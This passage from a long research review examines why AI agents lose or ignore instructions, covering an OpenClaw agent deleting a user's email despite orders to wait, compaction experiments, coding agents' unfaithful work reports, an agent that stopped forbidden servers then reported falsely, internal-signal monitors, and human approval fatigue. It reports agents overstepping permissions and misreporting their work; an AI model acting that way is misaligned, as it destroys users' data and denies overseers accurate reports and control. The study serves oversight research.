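People can also read and edit an agent's notes, whereas a rat's old maze routine could return after a new one had replaced it. Cerruti and colleagues removed almost all of the unauthorised actions by correcting a record. Liang and colleagues suggest that agents should store each permission with the occasion it came from, and ask the user before relying on a remembered preference to do something irreversible. They also recommend testing how agents behave with their notes rather than only reading the notes. A developer can delete a line that tells the agent never to ask for confirmation, but if the agent infers that rule from a narrower one each time it reads the notes, there is no such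 line to find or delete.

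## The agent that deleted an inbox without asking

An agent may also skip a confirmation because the instruction to ask for one has disappeared. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, gave this explanation in February 2026 after OpenClaw, an open-source agent she ran on a Mac mini, began deleting her email.

### What Yue reported

According to Tom's Hardware, OpenClaw was already archiving old email in some of Yue's accounts when she asked it to check another inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She added "don't action until I tell you to", but the agent started clearing the inbox without waiting. She told it to stop twice, in different words, but it carried on until she ran to the Mac mini and killed the processes.

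Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails, and quotes Yue's explanation. She wrote that the workflow had gone well for weeks on a small "toy" inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, during which the agent "lost my original instruction". Afterwards the agent apologised and told her it had saved a new rule to its memory, which was to show her the plan and get her approval before acting.

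Almost everything known about the incident comes from Yue. She posted screenshots of her orders to stop, as Krebs on Security (2026) notes, so the evidence for that part is not only her word. The cause is less certain. Slashdot's *Meta AI Security Researcher Said an OpenClaw Agent Ran Amok* reports only that she believes the volume of mail triggered compaction, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) also attributes the explanation to her. Confirming it would require reading the summary that replaced her conversation and finding the instruction missing.

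Yue also thought she might have failed to delete an instruction telling OpenClaw to be proactive, and called this "the part I haven't figured out yet". OpenClaw reads standing instructions from files, and she had deleted every line of that kind she could find. A leftover line could have had the same effect as a saved note that broadens a permission.

Compaction also doesn't explain why the agent kept deleting after she told it to stop, because she sent those messages after the deletions had begun. The program may have held her messages back until the agent finished what it was doing, or the model may have received them and carried on. People find it hard to stop partway through a practised sequence, but this is relevant only if the messages reached the model.

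The weeks of success on the toy inbox were probably less reassuring than they seemed. If that inbox was too small to fill the context window, Yue had only tested the agent while her instruction was still in its context.

### How compaction replaces a conversation

Programs that run agents differ in the details, but Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, describe a common procedure:

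1. After each turn, the program compares the number of tokens in the history with a threshold, typically 90% to 95% of the context window.
2. When the history reaches the threshold, the program sends it to a model, usually the one doing the task, and asks for a summary.
3. The program discards the old history and starts a new one with the summary and a message telling the agent to continue.
4. If the context window fills again, the model summarises the earlier summary along with everything that has happened since.

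If the first summary leaves out an instruction, the second can't include it unless someone repeats it or the agent finds it written elsewhere.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, had models summarise histories of about 100,000 tokens. The summaries averaged between 350 and 860 tokens, depending on the model and the kind of history. Summaries of 10,000-token histories were nearly as long. A summary of a longer history therefore has to cover far more material in about the same space, which leaves less room for a user's one-line instruction.

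Wang and colleagues measured how often instructions survive compaction. They wrote 15 side constraints, such as "Don't send any messages or emails on my behalf", and added each one to the first user message of 50 long chats, 50 tool-use histories and 50 research sessions. They then compacted the histories in several ways. On average, 17% of the constraints survived. Two of the methods shorten the text without using a model to summarize it, and these kept almost none. Excluding them, the average would be about 23%.

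Results also varied widely around the average. With OpenClaw's summary instructions, GPT-5.4-mini kept 98% of the constraints in research sessions and 7% in chats. In tool-use histories, an open model, gpt-oss-120b, kept 36% when the constraint was in the first user message, 57% when it was in the middle and 80% when it was in the last. The best summariser of tool-use histories kept about 90% when the histories were only 10,000 tokens long.

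### Why the goal survives and the condition doesn't

An agent cannot continue a task from a summary that omits the goal, the progress so far or the next step. It can continue without the instruction to ask first, although it needs that constraint to do the task correctly. Salle and colleagues suggest that this is why constraints are the first thing summaries leave out.

Some summary instructions encourage models to omit constraints. Anthropic's standard instructions, which Wang and colleagues reproduce, cover "the state, next steps, learnings etc." and do not mention constraints. But OpenClaw's version includes a heading for constraints and preferences, and models still leave them out. In Wang and colleagues' chats, adding an explicit order to preserve every lasting constraint raised the share kept from 1% to 25% with one model and from 3% to 38% with another, so most were still lost.

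Summaries of real conversations show the same bias towards the goal. Salle and colleagues took 44 coding sessions between people and agents and extracted 269 instructions that users had given before a compaction. The summaries that followed omitted 6% of the instructions about what to build, 36% of those about how to work, and 37% of those about what to leave alone. Overall, they omitted 19%, far less than in Wang and colleagues' tests. With a second model as judge, the overall figure was 24.5%.

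Repetition may explain part of the difference. An agent building a feature mentions it repeatedly as it works, and the code records what the user wanted. But an instruction to leave a file alone may appear once and leave no further trace. Wang and colleagues found that repeating a constraint made it more likely to survive, with most of the benefit coming from the first ten repetitions.

The losses also accumulate. In another experiment, Salle and colleagues asked agents to rebuild existing programs under three rules: do not copy the original, do not use the internet, and write an original implementation. On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. If every summary had dropped rules at the rate of the first, only about 3% of the rules would have survived to the tenth, but 36% did. The differences between models were large enough to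 explain this gap. Claude Opus 4.6 left out an average of 0.51 rules per summary, while GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.73.

An agent can lose rules without getting worse at its task. When Salle and colleagues varied how early compaction began, scores hardly changed for the two models that compacted often and had the largest context windows. A developer who checks only whether the task was completed would therefore have little reason to suspect that the agent had lost any rules.

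### Rebuilding the inbox

Wang and colleagues also recreated Yue's situation. They gave gpt-oss-120b a simulated mailbox of 460 emails, about 157,000 tokens, and tools to list, read and delete them. The user asked for suggestions and told the agent not to act without instruction. Whenever the agent paused, a scripted user told it to keep going but never approved a deletion. When the history reached 100,000 tokens, the program compacted it using OpenClaw's summary instructions.

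They did this 20 times, then continued from each summary five times, each with a different phrase, such as "Continue." or "Go on.", which made 100 sessions. The agent never deleted anything before compaction, but afterwards it deleted email without approval in 30 sessions. When the scripted user restated the instruction in the first message after compaction, the number fell to 13.

Only 25 of the 100 sessions continued from a summary that still contained the instruction. The agent deleted email in 2 of those 25 (8%) and in 28 of the other 75 (37%). Most sessions without the instruction therefore had no deletion, so an agent that behaves well after a compaction may still have lost the rule. The sessions were also not fully independent, because each group of five shared a summary.

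In one illustrated session, the summary omitted the instruction and also changed the agent's goal. The user had asked for suggestions, but the summary described the task as deleting promotional and spam email.

### Taking a rule out and putting it back

Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested seven models on nine rules, such as one against emailing anyone outside the company. Each session gave the agent a rule, then a stretch of harmless work, then a request it could fulfil only by breaking the rule. A program checked the final tool call to determine whether the agent had broken the rule.

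No model broke a rule while the full history was in view. After one compaction, the models broke rules in 30% of sessions, ranging from none for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. Violations of rules specific to an organisation, such as a spending limit, rose from zero to 50%, while violations of rules that models tend to follow anyway because of their training, such as not revealing personal data, rose to only 6%. Yue's instruction to wait resembled the organisation-specific rules, because a model would not infer it from a request to tidy an inbox.

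Chen also swapped the summaries between models and found that how often an agent broke rules depended heavily on which model had written its summary. GLM-5.1 broke rules in 7% of sessions with its own summaries and 53% with DeepSeek's. DeepSeek broke them in 93% of sessions with its own summaries and 13% with GLM's. These tests used only the five organisational rules, with 15 sessions for each pairing.

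In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) controlled what the summary contained. Five models worked through simulated jobs such as recovering a cloud service or buying from a supplier. Once an agent had finished the permitted steps, it gained access to a tool for a forbidden action, but it could always stop and report or ask for approval instead. The researchers compared agents given the full history, a summary that included the constraints, or a summary that left them out.

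The table compares these results with those from the inbox. Each figure is the share of sessions in which the agent did something it had been told not to do.

| Experiment | Full history | Summary with the instruction | Summary without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues: simulated inbox | 0 of 100 | 2 of 25 | 28 of 75 |
| Chen: sample of compacted sessions | 0% | 0 of 18 | 40% of 63 |
| Chen: GLM-5.1 with edited summaries | 0% | 0% | 60% |
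| Ying and colleagues: four kinds of job | 0% | 0% | 87% |

In the first two rows, the models selected what to keep, so a summary that lost the instruction may also have been worse in other ways. The last two rows are better evidence of cause because the researchers added or removed the instruction themselves. They show that shortening the history is harmless in these tasks as long as the instruction is kept.

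For the 87% figure, Ying and colleagues deliberately left the constraints out of the summaries and chose four kinds of job in which agents often misbehaved without them. The figure therefore does not measure how often compaction causes trouble in practice. Across all ten kinds of job in the wider comparison, the rate was 62% without the constraints and zero with them.

### Instructions that weaken without disappearing

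An instruction can also lose influence while it is still in the context window. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, Gamage (2026) gave models formatting rules near the start of a simulated debugging session. Some rules told the model to include something, such as an incident number, and others told it to avoid something, such as bullet points. After 5 to 25 turns, the user asked for a long incident report.

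Mistral Large 3 obeyed the rule against bullet points in 73% of reports at turn 5 and 20% at turn 25, although it always included the required incident number. Gemma 4 31B obeyed both rules throughout. Gamage concludes that prohibitions fade as the conversation grows while requirements last, but Mistral still avoided the word "however" in at least 90% of reports at every length. Most of its decline in compliance came from bullet points and code blocks, which are natural in a technical report.

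Gamage favours the explanation that the growing text draws the model's attention away from the rules. The model may instead be copying its earlier replies. Once it has used a bulleted list, the history contains an example of breaking the rule against lists, whereas each reply with the incident number adds an example of following the rule to include it. Gamage accepts that the experiment cannot fully separate these explanations, and suggests testing models on long histories in which every earlier reply obeys the rules.

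Wang and colleagues found further signs of weakening in tests where a model chose between obeying and breaking a constraint. In tool-use histories, gpt-oss-120b chose the obedient answer 46% of the time when the history contained no constraint, and only 65% of the time when the constraint came at the start of the complete history. It obeyed 98% of the time when the constraint came after a compacted history, just before the question.

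One reason for caution is that each tool-use history joined about seven separate jobs, so a model could reasonably have assumed that an instruction from the first job no longer applied. But the research sessions were continuous, and the model still obeyed only 71% of the time when the constraint came at the start. Another reason is that the instruction in the best position had much less text around it, so the comparison does not separate the effect of distance from the effect of length.

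### Deletion, weakening or routine

If compaction causes these failures by deleting the instruction, restoring the instruction should prevent them. Restoring it prevented all of these failures in Chen's test with GLM-5.1 and in Ying and colleagues' jobs, and some in the simulated inbox. If the instruction instead weakens as the context grows, violations should appear before compaction. The inbox experiment had none before compaction, even as the history reached 100,000 tokens with the instruction near its start. Chen's test is consistent with this, but its uncompacted history was only 5,900 tokens long.

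Deletion of the instruction is therefore the best-supported explanation for most of the failures after compaction, and a plausible one for Yue's inbox. It does not explain every failure, because Wang and colleagues' agent still deleted email in 13 sessions where the instruction had been restated. In one, it wrote its own approval-like statement and then deleted a message. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time, eventually removing eight emails. Because it asked, the agent evidently still had the instruction in that session, but asking did not stop it from deleting.

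In an earlier experiment by Ying and colleagues, covering six other kinds of job, agents with their constraints intact still took a forbidden action in 9% of the sessions where one was available. Salle and colleagues observed that their agents began breaking the rules on rebuilding programs before the first compaction, so losing the rules cannot have caused the first violations.

The restated instruction's influence could have weakened as the context grew again, which would account for some of the 13 remaining inbox failures. But the agent had followed the original instruction over a similar length of context, so something else had probably changed. The summary may have described the task as deleting email, leaving the agent to choose between that goal and the restated instruction. Researchers could test this by correcting the goal in the summary as well as restoring the instruction. If the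 13 failures disappeared, the altered goal would be the likely cause.

A familiar routine is harder to rule out as a cause for Yue's agent than for the simulated one. Her agent had been archiving mail in other accounts, so its history may have held many examples of acting on messages without asking. If so, its error would resemble a capture error, except that the agent would have been copying those examples rather than following a routine learned over years of practice. The simulated agent had deleted nothing before compaction but still deleted email afterwards. So the failure doesn't require a routine of deleting messages within the session, although such a routine might make it more likely.

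None of these experiments varied how much routine work came first. Researchers could have an agent archive mail in zero, five or fifty accounts, then ask it only to make suggestions for the next account, keeping that instruction in its context window. If the agent deleted more mail without approval after doing more archiving, that would be evidence that the routine leads it to act despite the instruction.

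### A person who loses their place

The agent's behaviour resembles that of a student who returns to a half-made cup of coffee after an interruption and adds the sugar twice. Both resume the task competently but with a faulty record of what it requires. An investigator can search the agent's summary for the instruction, restore it if it is missing, and rerun the agent from the same point, but cannot do this with a student's memory.

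### Keeping instructions outside the summary

The obvious remedy is to store instructions separately from the summary. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message as it arrived and add any lasting constraint to a list, which the program attached to the summary after compaction. The list captured 90% to 95% of the constraints, depending on the kind of history, and the share of answers that followed them rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%.

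Chen's version copies each rule word for word into the new context after every compaction. In the main tests without deliberate interference, this reduced violations to zero and added about 47 tokens each time. The rules did not make agents needlessly cautious, since agents still completed 99% of the permitted actions in a separate test. Rules were equally safe in the system message, a block of standing instructions that some programs do not compact, but they were vulnerable when they came from a user's message or a memory entry that the program compacted.

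A separate list can still fail. The small model missed some constraints, most often those about what the agent may do, which include instructions like Yue's. The list also has to change when the user's instructions change. "Don't act until I tell you to" should come off the list once the user approves the deletions, or the agent may keep waiting for permission it already has.

The 13 deletions that came after the instruction was restated are a more serious limit, because attaching a list to the summary also restates the instruction. A fixed rule that blocked deletions until the user confirmed them would have protected the email in the simulated mailbox, even if the agent lost or ignored the instruction.

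## When coding agents check their work and what they report

A fixed rule can block a deletion but cannot verify that a repair does what the user wanted, so users rely on the agent to check its work and report accurately what it did. Researchers can study both behaviours in coding agents because tests score the finished work and the program running the agent logs every tool call.

### How much agents verify, and when

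In *Goal-Aware Dynamic Multi-Agent Collaboration for Long-Horizon Tasks*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 193 agent trajectories totalling 4,842 steps. The agents worked on 45 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2, a collection of difficult command-line jobs. The trajectories came from five combinations of a model and a program to run it.

Another model, GPT-5.5, labelled each step using the agent's reasoning, command and result. It split what the agent had written by percentage among planning, acting, interpreting a result, verifying, correcting an earlier mistake, off-task work and anything else, so one step might be 70% acting and 30% verifying. Verifying meant checking whether the result met the task's requirements.

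Verification made up at most 14% of the agents' output. The agents did almost no verification early in their trajectories and the most in the final fifth. The researchers ranked the trajectories by the share of output spent on verification and divided them into three equal groups. Agents passed 36% of the tasks in the group that verified least and 74% in the group that verified most. Every passing trajectory included some verification.

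This is a correlation, so more checking might not have raised the pass rate. Task difficulty could affect both. An agent that gets stuck on a hard task may never have a finished result to verify, and the extra work also makes verification a smaller share of its output. The groups also mixed the five combinations, whose overall pass rates ranged from 41% to 63%. To measure the effect of checking, researchers would have to give the same agent the same tasks and assign extra checks at random.

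The timing is also hard to interpret. An agent cannot test a repair before writing it, so some verification has to come late. An agent that reads a failed test result and changes its plan is monitoring its work, but GPT-5.5 may have labelled that as interpretation or correction. Shen and colleagues also did not measure how routine each step was, so their result cannot show whether agents check less during familiar work, as the research on people would predict.

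They then built a system in which an agent cannot decide alone that a task is finished. The system runs any available tests, and then a model with a fresh context has to cite evidence that each requirement is met. With the model Qwen3.7-Plus, this system solved 64.0% of the 89 tasks in a newer version of the benchmark, compared with 56.2% for a simple agent. The system can also split a task between several agents, but it did so on only 2 of the 89 tasks, so splitting explains little of the gain. The system also changed which parts of the history the agent received, so the separate check may not account for all of the gain.

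### Where errors enter

A check at the end of a run comes late if the error entered near the beginning. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, studied 95 failed runs by multi-agent systems, mostly on question-answering tasks. A Claude model read each run in full and recorded where the error entered, when it became visible and whether anything in the run contradicted it.

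Half of the errors occurred within the first 18% of the run, and the failure typically became visible after another 67% of the run. In 42% of runs, the first error was a wrong decision despite adequate information. In 26%, an agent made something up, such as a fact it had not looked up or a check it had not done. In 11%, an agent misread or dropped a result.

In 68 of the 95 runs, evidence contradicting the error appeared before the run failed. Agents acted on it in only 7 of those runs. In 41, an agent received the evidence and never mentioned it, and in 19, an agent acknowledged it but carried on. One agent noted that the distances it was checking were "simulated" but still reported the results as verified.

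An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the error. Typically, the agents changed their next action but kept the false belief behind it. Similarly, the Detroit crew fixed their automatic throttle and continued the takeoff without asking why it had been off.

Wang and colleagues studied only failures, so their figures do not show how often agents notice evidence and recover. A model wrote the annotations, and no person has checked them systematically. However, people had already marked the decisive mistake in 88 of the runs, and in 59% of those the model placed the start of the error within one step of that mistake.

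One reason agents overlook evidence may be that they have to find it among many earlier steps they don't need. In a sample of steps from Shen and colleagues' trajectories, the number of earlier steps grew from about 5 to about 30 over a run, but the number an agent needed for its current step grew only from 1.4 to 3.0.

### A test that nobody ran

Wang and colleagues also traced a published failure by HyperAgent, a system in which a planner assigns work to other agents. HyperAgent had to fix a bug in Matplotlib, a charting library, where moving one kind of slider stopped other controls from responding.

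After the planner settled on a change, a second agent, the executor, wrote and ran a test script. The script opened a chart in a window and waited for somebody to move the slider. Nobody did, and the only output was a message about fonts. The executor recognised that a person would have to operate the chart by hand.

The executor introduced the error in its report to the planner. The report described how to carry out the test, gave the expected output, and concluded that the problem "has been resolved". It ended with "The above output is just an example."

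The planner should have caught the error, because the warning was in the report it had just received. The repair may have been correct, but nobody had tested it when the planner thanked the executor for running the test, stated that the solution had been tested, and ended the task.

Like the Delta pilot who answered quickly about the flaps, the planner confirmed a check without the evidence for it. The pilot had made the same check on many earlier flights, but nothing in the case suggests that repeated uneventful tests had made the planner careless. Wang and colleagues suggest that a planner should accept the word "tested" only after reading a record of the test for itself.

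For the 95 failed runs, the Claude model also judged which safeguards could have detected the error and acted on it.

| Safeguard | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|
| A separate judge that reads evidence the agents did not use | 74% |
| A fixed statement of the task and its limits, made at the start | 67% |
| Checking beliefs against the actual files or web pages before acting | 43% |
| A rule that stops a run when it stalls | 40% |
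| A recorded source for every stored fact | 38% |
| Review by a person | 33% |
| Tests | 21% |

Nobody reran the tasks with these safeguards, so the percentages show where a safeguard might have helped, not how often it would have worked. Returning the agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in only 35 runs. In most of the others, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for stopping, so the agent would probably have made the same error again.

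### What a report leaves out

A developer who was away while the agent worked often has only its final report to go on. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared 5,115 final reports with the logs of the same sessions. The sessions came from SWE-chat, a public collection of developers' real work with coding agents.

They split each report into separate claims and matched each claim to at most one action in the log. Omission is the share of actions that no claim refers to:

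omission = 1 − (actions that at least one claim refers to) / (all actions in the log)

Suppose an agent takes ten steps. It reads three files, edits one, runs the tests, reads another file, makes a second edit, runs the tests again, reviews its changes and deletes a temporary folder. It then reports, "I fixed the date error. All tests pass." The first claim matches one of the edits and the second matches a test run, so omission, the share of steps that no claim matches, is 1 − 2/10, or 0.8.

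In the real sessions, omission averaged 0.906, so about one action in eleven was mentioned in the reports. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report had four claims. Each claim can match only one action, so a sentence such as "I updated all six test files" would count as mentioning a single action. With four claims about 59 actions, omission is at least 1 − 4/59, or about 0.93. The high average therefore mostly reflects how short the reports are.

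The formula gives every action the same weight. In the ten-step example, few users would mind if the report left out the files the agent read, but some would want to know that it deleted a folder. The omission rate was only about 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, so an incomplete report is weak evidence that the work went wrong.

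Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also asked whether reports drift towards what the agent had planned to do. This is close to one of the predictions from research on people, that they fill gaps in memory with how a task usually goes. The researchers reduced the plan, the log and the report to sequences of basic actions, such as reading, writing and running a command. They then calculated

drift = (share of the report found in order in the plan) − (share found in order in the log)

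An agent might plan to read, edit and test, but only read and edit, then report that it edited and tested. All of the report matches the plan but only half matches the log, so drift is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Across 2,327 sessions, drift tended to be higher the further the agent had departed from its plan, with a correlation of 0.55.

Part of this correlation follows from how drift is defined. When the log contains every planned step in order, any part of the report that fits the plan must also fit the log, so drift cannot be positive. The positive values in other sessions are more informative. In the sessions that departed furthest from the plan, reports tended to resemble the plan more than the log. But a plan for one job is not a long-practised routine, so these reports are only partly like a person's account of what usually happens.

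### Claims that the log contradicts

Leaving out a step is different from reporting one that never happened. In one session, the agent reported "All tests pass" although it had only searched the test files, not run them. In another, it reported pushing changes to a shared repository, but the log contained no push.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tried to measure how common such claims are by using a model to judge whether the log supported each one. To test the model, they judged 99 claims by hand. The model found support for 66 of them, and the researchers found support for 36. The two sets of judgments agreed on 55 claims, when about 45 agreements would be expected by chance. The researchers therefore drew no conclusion from the model's overall figure of 35.3% unsupported claims, which they regard as a lower bound because the model found support too often.

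*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence. One researcher compared 435 reports from SWE-chat with the records of the work, and another verified the judgements. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37%). They counted a claim as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or did not fully establish it, so some of these claims may have been true.

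Yang and colleagues also studied 339 claims that an agent had withdrawn or corrected after a user challenged it. In 69% of them, the agent had overstated its success. One agent changed a program that kept failing because its database tables were missing, and reported that the tables would now exist. The user restarted the program and got the same errors. The agent had made the change it described but had not checked that it worked. The new code skipped every command that would have created a table.

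Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested a simpler kind of claim. They planted defects in collections of files, such as the code for a billing service, then asked 12 models to review the files and explain what their review had covered. They counted a file as seen if the agent received even one line that appeared in no other file.

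| Outcome | Runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent saw part of every file | 366 | 32% |
| Agent missed files and said so | 152 | 77% |
| Agent missed files and did not mention it | 213 | 42% |
| Agent missed files and claimed a complete review | 409 | 58% |

Agents missed at least one file in 68% of runs. In 80% of those runs, they claimed the review was complete or did not mention the omission. Agents that admitted the omission missed the most defects, but their users knew the review was incomplete.

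These rates probably don't apply to ordinary work, because Smyth and colleagues made the tasks demanding after finding that simpler ones did not reliably produce false claims. They suspect that training rewards agents for appearing to finish, but did not test this.

Lost context probably doesn't explain most of these claims, since each collection of files fitted within every model's context window. An agent that delegates part of a review may not receive a full record of what its helpers read. But in a separate experiment that banned delegation, the GPT models still misled the user in nearly all of their incomplete reviews.

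An agent can make a false claim without detecting the error. For example, it may write "I reviewed every file" without comparing its tool calls with the list of files. If skipping this check causes the false claim, showing the agent its log before it reports should help.

### Supplying the log before the report

Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026), in *The Agent Knew*, ran such a test on four open models. The agents worked on simulated office and computing tasks. Each task had two versions that differed in one fact, which determined whether the agent had permission to take an important action.

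In one task, an agent had to reduce a company's cloud computing bill. It learned that another team had reserved a group of servers and that nobody was allowed to stop them. It stopped them anyway, then wrote in its reasoning that it should have asked first. It then asked for permission as though the servers were still running, and the other team refused. In its final report, the agent told the user that the bill could not come down "with the stop denied", although it had already stopped the servers.

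In 1,081 cases, an agent had seen the relevant fact and still acted without permission. Of the reports in these cases, 70% of those that followed a late request like this one were false, compared with 8% of the other reports. Much of that gap comes from differences between the models. One model, Muse, made most of the late requests and reported falsely about 70% of the time whether or not it had made one. Within the same model and type of task, false reports were 2.8 times as likely after a late request.

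The researchers then returned to the point just before the final report and added one message. This was either a plain request for a report, a general reminder, the true log of the agent's actions, or a form with headings for what the agent had done, its evidence, any limitations and the next step. After late requests for permission, the log reduced the rate of false reports only from 80% to 71%. The log gathered facts that were already in the agent's context and put them in one place just before the agent needed them.

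The form reduced the rate of false reports after late requests from 76% to 53%. But when the researchers tested the form on one model, gpt-oss-20b, in every case where the agent had seen the relevant fact, the rate rose from 16% to 42%. In one case, the agent had used a colleague's personal access token and, when asked for a report without the form, did not mention whose token it was. On the form, it wrote under limitations that no step had violated any policy.

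Fayyazi and colleagues call these reports lies. The agents clearly had the facts, and some had stated them in their reasoning, but this does not show that they intended to deceive. After the refusal in the server case, the agent reasoned "So we cannot stop" the servers, as if it had not already stopped them. It may have based its report on the most recent message and ignored its earlier action. Either way, forgetting, in the sense of losing the record, did not cause these reports.

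### Internal signals before an unauthorised action

A typist's fingers can slow after an error that the typist does not report. Fayyazi and colleagues looked for a comparable signal inside the models, mainly before an action rather than after it. They recorded the numbers that pass between a model's layers and found a weighted sum of them that predicted whether the agent was about to act without permission. So that the sum would not just track risky kinds of action, they included the same actions from versions of the tasks where the agent had permission.

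The table compares this internal signal with a second model that read the agent's reasoning. Each score is the chance that a randomly chosen bad case ranks above a randomly chosen good one from the same model and type of task. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Moment | Internal signal | Model reading the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Just after the agent reads the relevant fact | 0.58 | 0.55 |
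| After its reasoning, just before the tool call | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Before the report | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Before the report, after a warning not to write about permissions | 0.81 | 0.65 |

Just before the action, the internal signal was strong but no better than reading the agent's reasoning, because the agent had usually written out its plan by then. Before the report, the signal had a clearer advantage over reading the reasoning when a warning had discouraged the agent from writing about permissions. The signal might also help when an agent acts without writing any reasoning, but the experiment did not test that.

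Even a strong signal would give many false alarms if unauthorised actions were rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 important actions are unauthorised, and the signal flags 90% of those and 10% of the rest. It would then raise 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones.

In the digit task, people's P300 was weaker before lapses, a sign of fading attention. The models, by contrast, contained information just before the agent acted that the action was unauthorised, so the agent seems not to have lost track of the rule in these cases. But a model can contain information it does not use, so this does not prove that the agent weighed the rule and rejected it.

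Fayyazi and colleagues think the signal reflects whether the agent believes it has permission. In a separate test, attackers hid instructions in a tool's results and signed them with the user's name. The agents treated these instructions as real requests, and the signal missed the problem until the researchers adjusted it using examples of such attacks.

If this interpretation is right, the signal could help explain other missed checks. It should be strong when the agent acts against an instruction it still has, and weak when compaction has removed the instruction or when the agent believes it has permission because of an over-broad note. A test could look at an agent that takes many similar actions the user has allowed and then one the user has not, with the instruction still in the context window. If the signal faded before that last action, that would be evidence that routine work weakens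 an agent's monitoring.

### Three things that look like forgetting

The agent that took ten steps may fail to mention the folder it deleted because it wrote a short summary. If it reports that it deleted nothing, it has made a false claim. Either report could also happen because compaction removed the deletion from the agent's history before it wrote the report.

| Cause | What the full log contains | What the agent had in its context | What might help |
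|---|---|---|---|
| Short summary | An action that the report leaves out | A record of the action | Asking about particular actions |
| False claim | Evidence against the report | The same evidence | Checking each claim against the log |
| Lost record | The action or instruction | No record of it | Restoring the record and asking again |

An investigator cannot distinguish these causes using the final report alone. They also need the log of tool calls and the exact text the model received when it wrote the report. Unlike a person's memory, the log is usually complete and stored outside the agent, so it survives even if the agent loses its own copy of its history.

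Using the log still takes some care. Coding programs store the work of helper agents in different ways, so Smyth and colleagues had to combine those records before they could tell which files any agent had read. They also cite METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts from one hacking incident. A log is therefore more trustworthy if the agent cannot write to it.

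In 25 of 58 runs by one system that Wang and colleagues examined, a content filter stopped the agent in charge, and the program then printed a final answer that no agent had produced.

Nobody has yet used these logs to test whether familiarity affects what agents report. Researchers could compare how accurately agents report common and rare actions that matter equally to the user, using only sessions where the agent still had its full history when it wrote the report. If agents resemble people here, they would leave out or misdescribe a rare action most often when it came in the middle of a familiar sequence, and report the sequence as if it had gone as usual.

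## Developers approving an agent's actions one by one

Unlike a final report, a permission prompt lets a developer stop a mistake before the agent makes it. Here it is the developer's attention that may fade.

### What the prompt shows

Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code illustrates a typical prompt with a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command `npm test`, and a notice that the command requires approval. The developer has four choices: yes, yes without being asked again about such commands, yes with a switch to automated review, or no. According to Anthropic's page on permissions, "don't ask again" lasts permanently in that project for shell commands, but only until the session ends for file edits.

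When Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced automated review, Claude Code's default was to ask the developer before every file edit and shell command. According to Anthropic, this meant dozens or hundreds of decisions a day. OpenAI's Codex runs most actions in a sandbox, a restricted environment where they can do little damage, and asks only about the rest. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot in which Codex's approach would have interrupted the developer 720 times in 10,000 actions.

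Even a developer who reads an approval prompt carefully may not learn much from it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out that most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever the script contains.

### One dangerous command per session

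In August 2026, Anthropic published a test of how well people review these prompts. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it ran nothing dangerous.

The testers refused the command in 143 sessions (13.6%). Anthropic's automated classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the testers and the classifier disagreed, so the rest of the table can be calculated.

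| | Person refused | Person approved |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 |

People refused only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. If their failures had been unrelated to the classifier's, people would have refused about 16. Together, people and the classifier would have stopped 89.6% of the commands, barely more than the classifier alone.

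Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's refusal rate did not change. At these rates, if 100 long sessions each contained one dangerous command near the end, people would approve it in 95 and the classifier would allow it in 11. If a person also reviewed everything the classifier allowed, they would probably stop fewer than one of those 11.

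The fall from 17% to 5% is what the research on cockpit checklists would predict, and this test adds a count that research lacked, of missed faults after different numbers of uneventful checks. The comparison is imperfect because each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people, and Anthropic does not give the size of either group. If the testers who reached 50 prompts were also the ones who clicked quickly, part of the fall would be due to differences between the testers rather than to the number of prompts they had seen.

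Repetition within the session also explains only a small part of the failure, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early on. They may have already had the habit of approving, failed to understand the commands, or cared little about files that weren't theirs. Developers working on their own code have more to lose and might do better. Anthropic published the test when it made automated review the default on most of its plans, so it was also justifying a change to its product.

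### Ninety-seven commands in a hundred, but six plans in ten

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it proposes before starting work. This fits the prediction, drawn partly from the start-and-end activity in rats, that people attend more at the start of a sequence than in the middle. But a rejection rate depends on the quality of what people review as well as on their attention:

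rejection rate = b × c + (1 − b) × f

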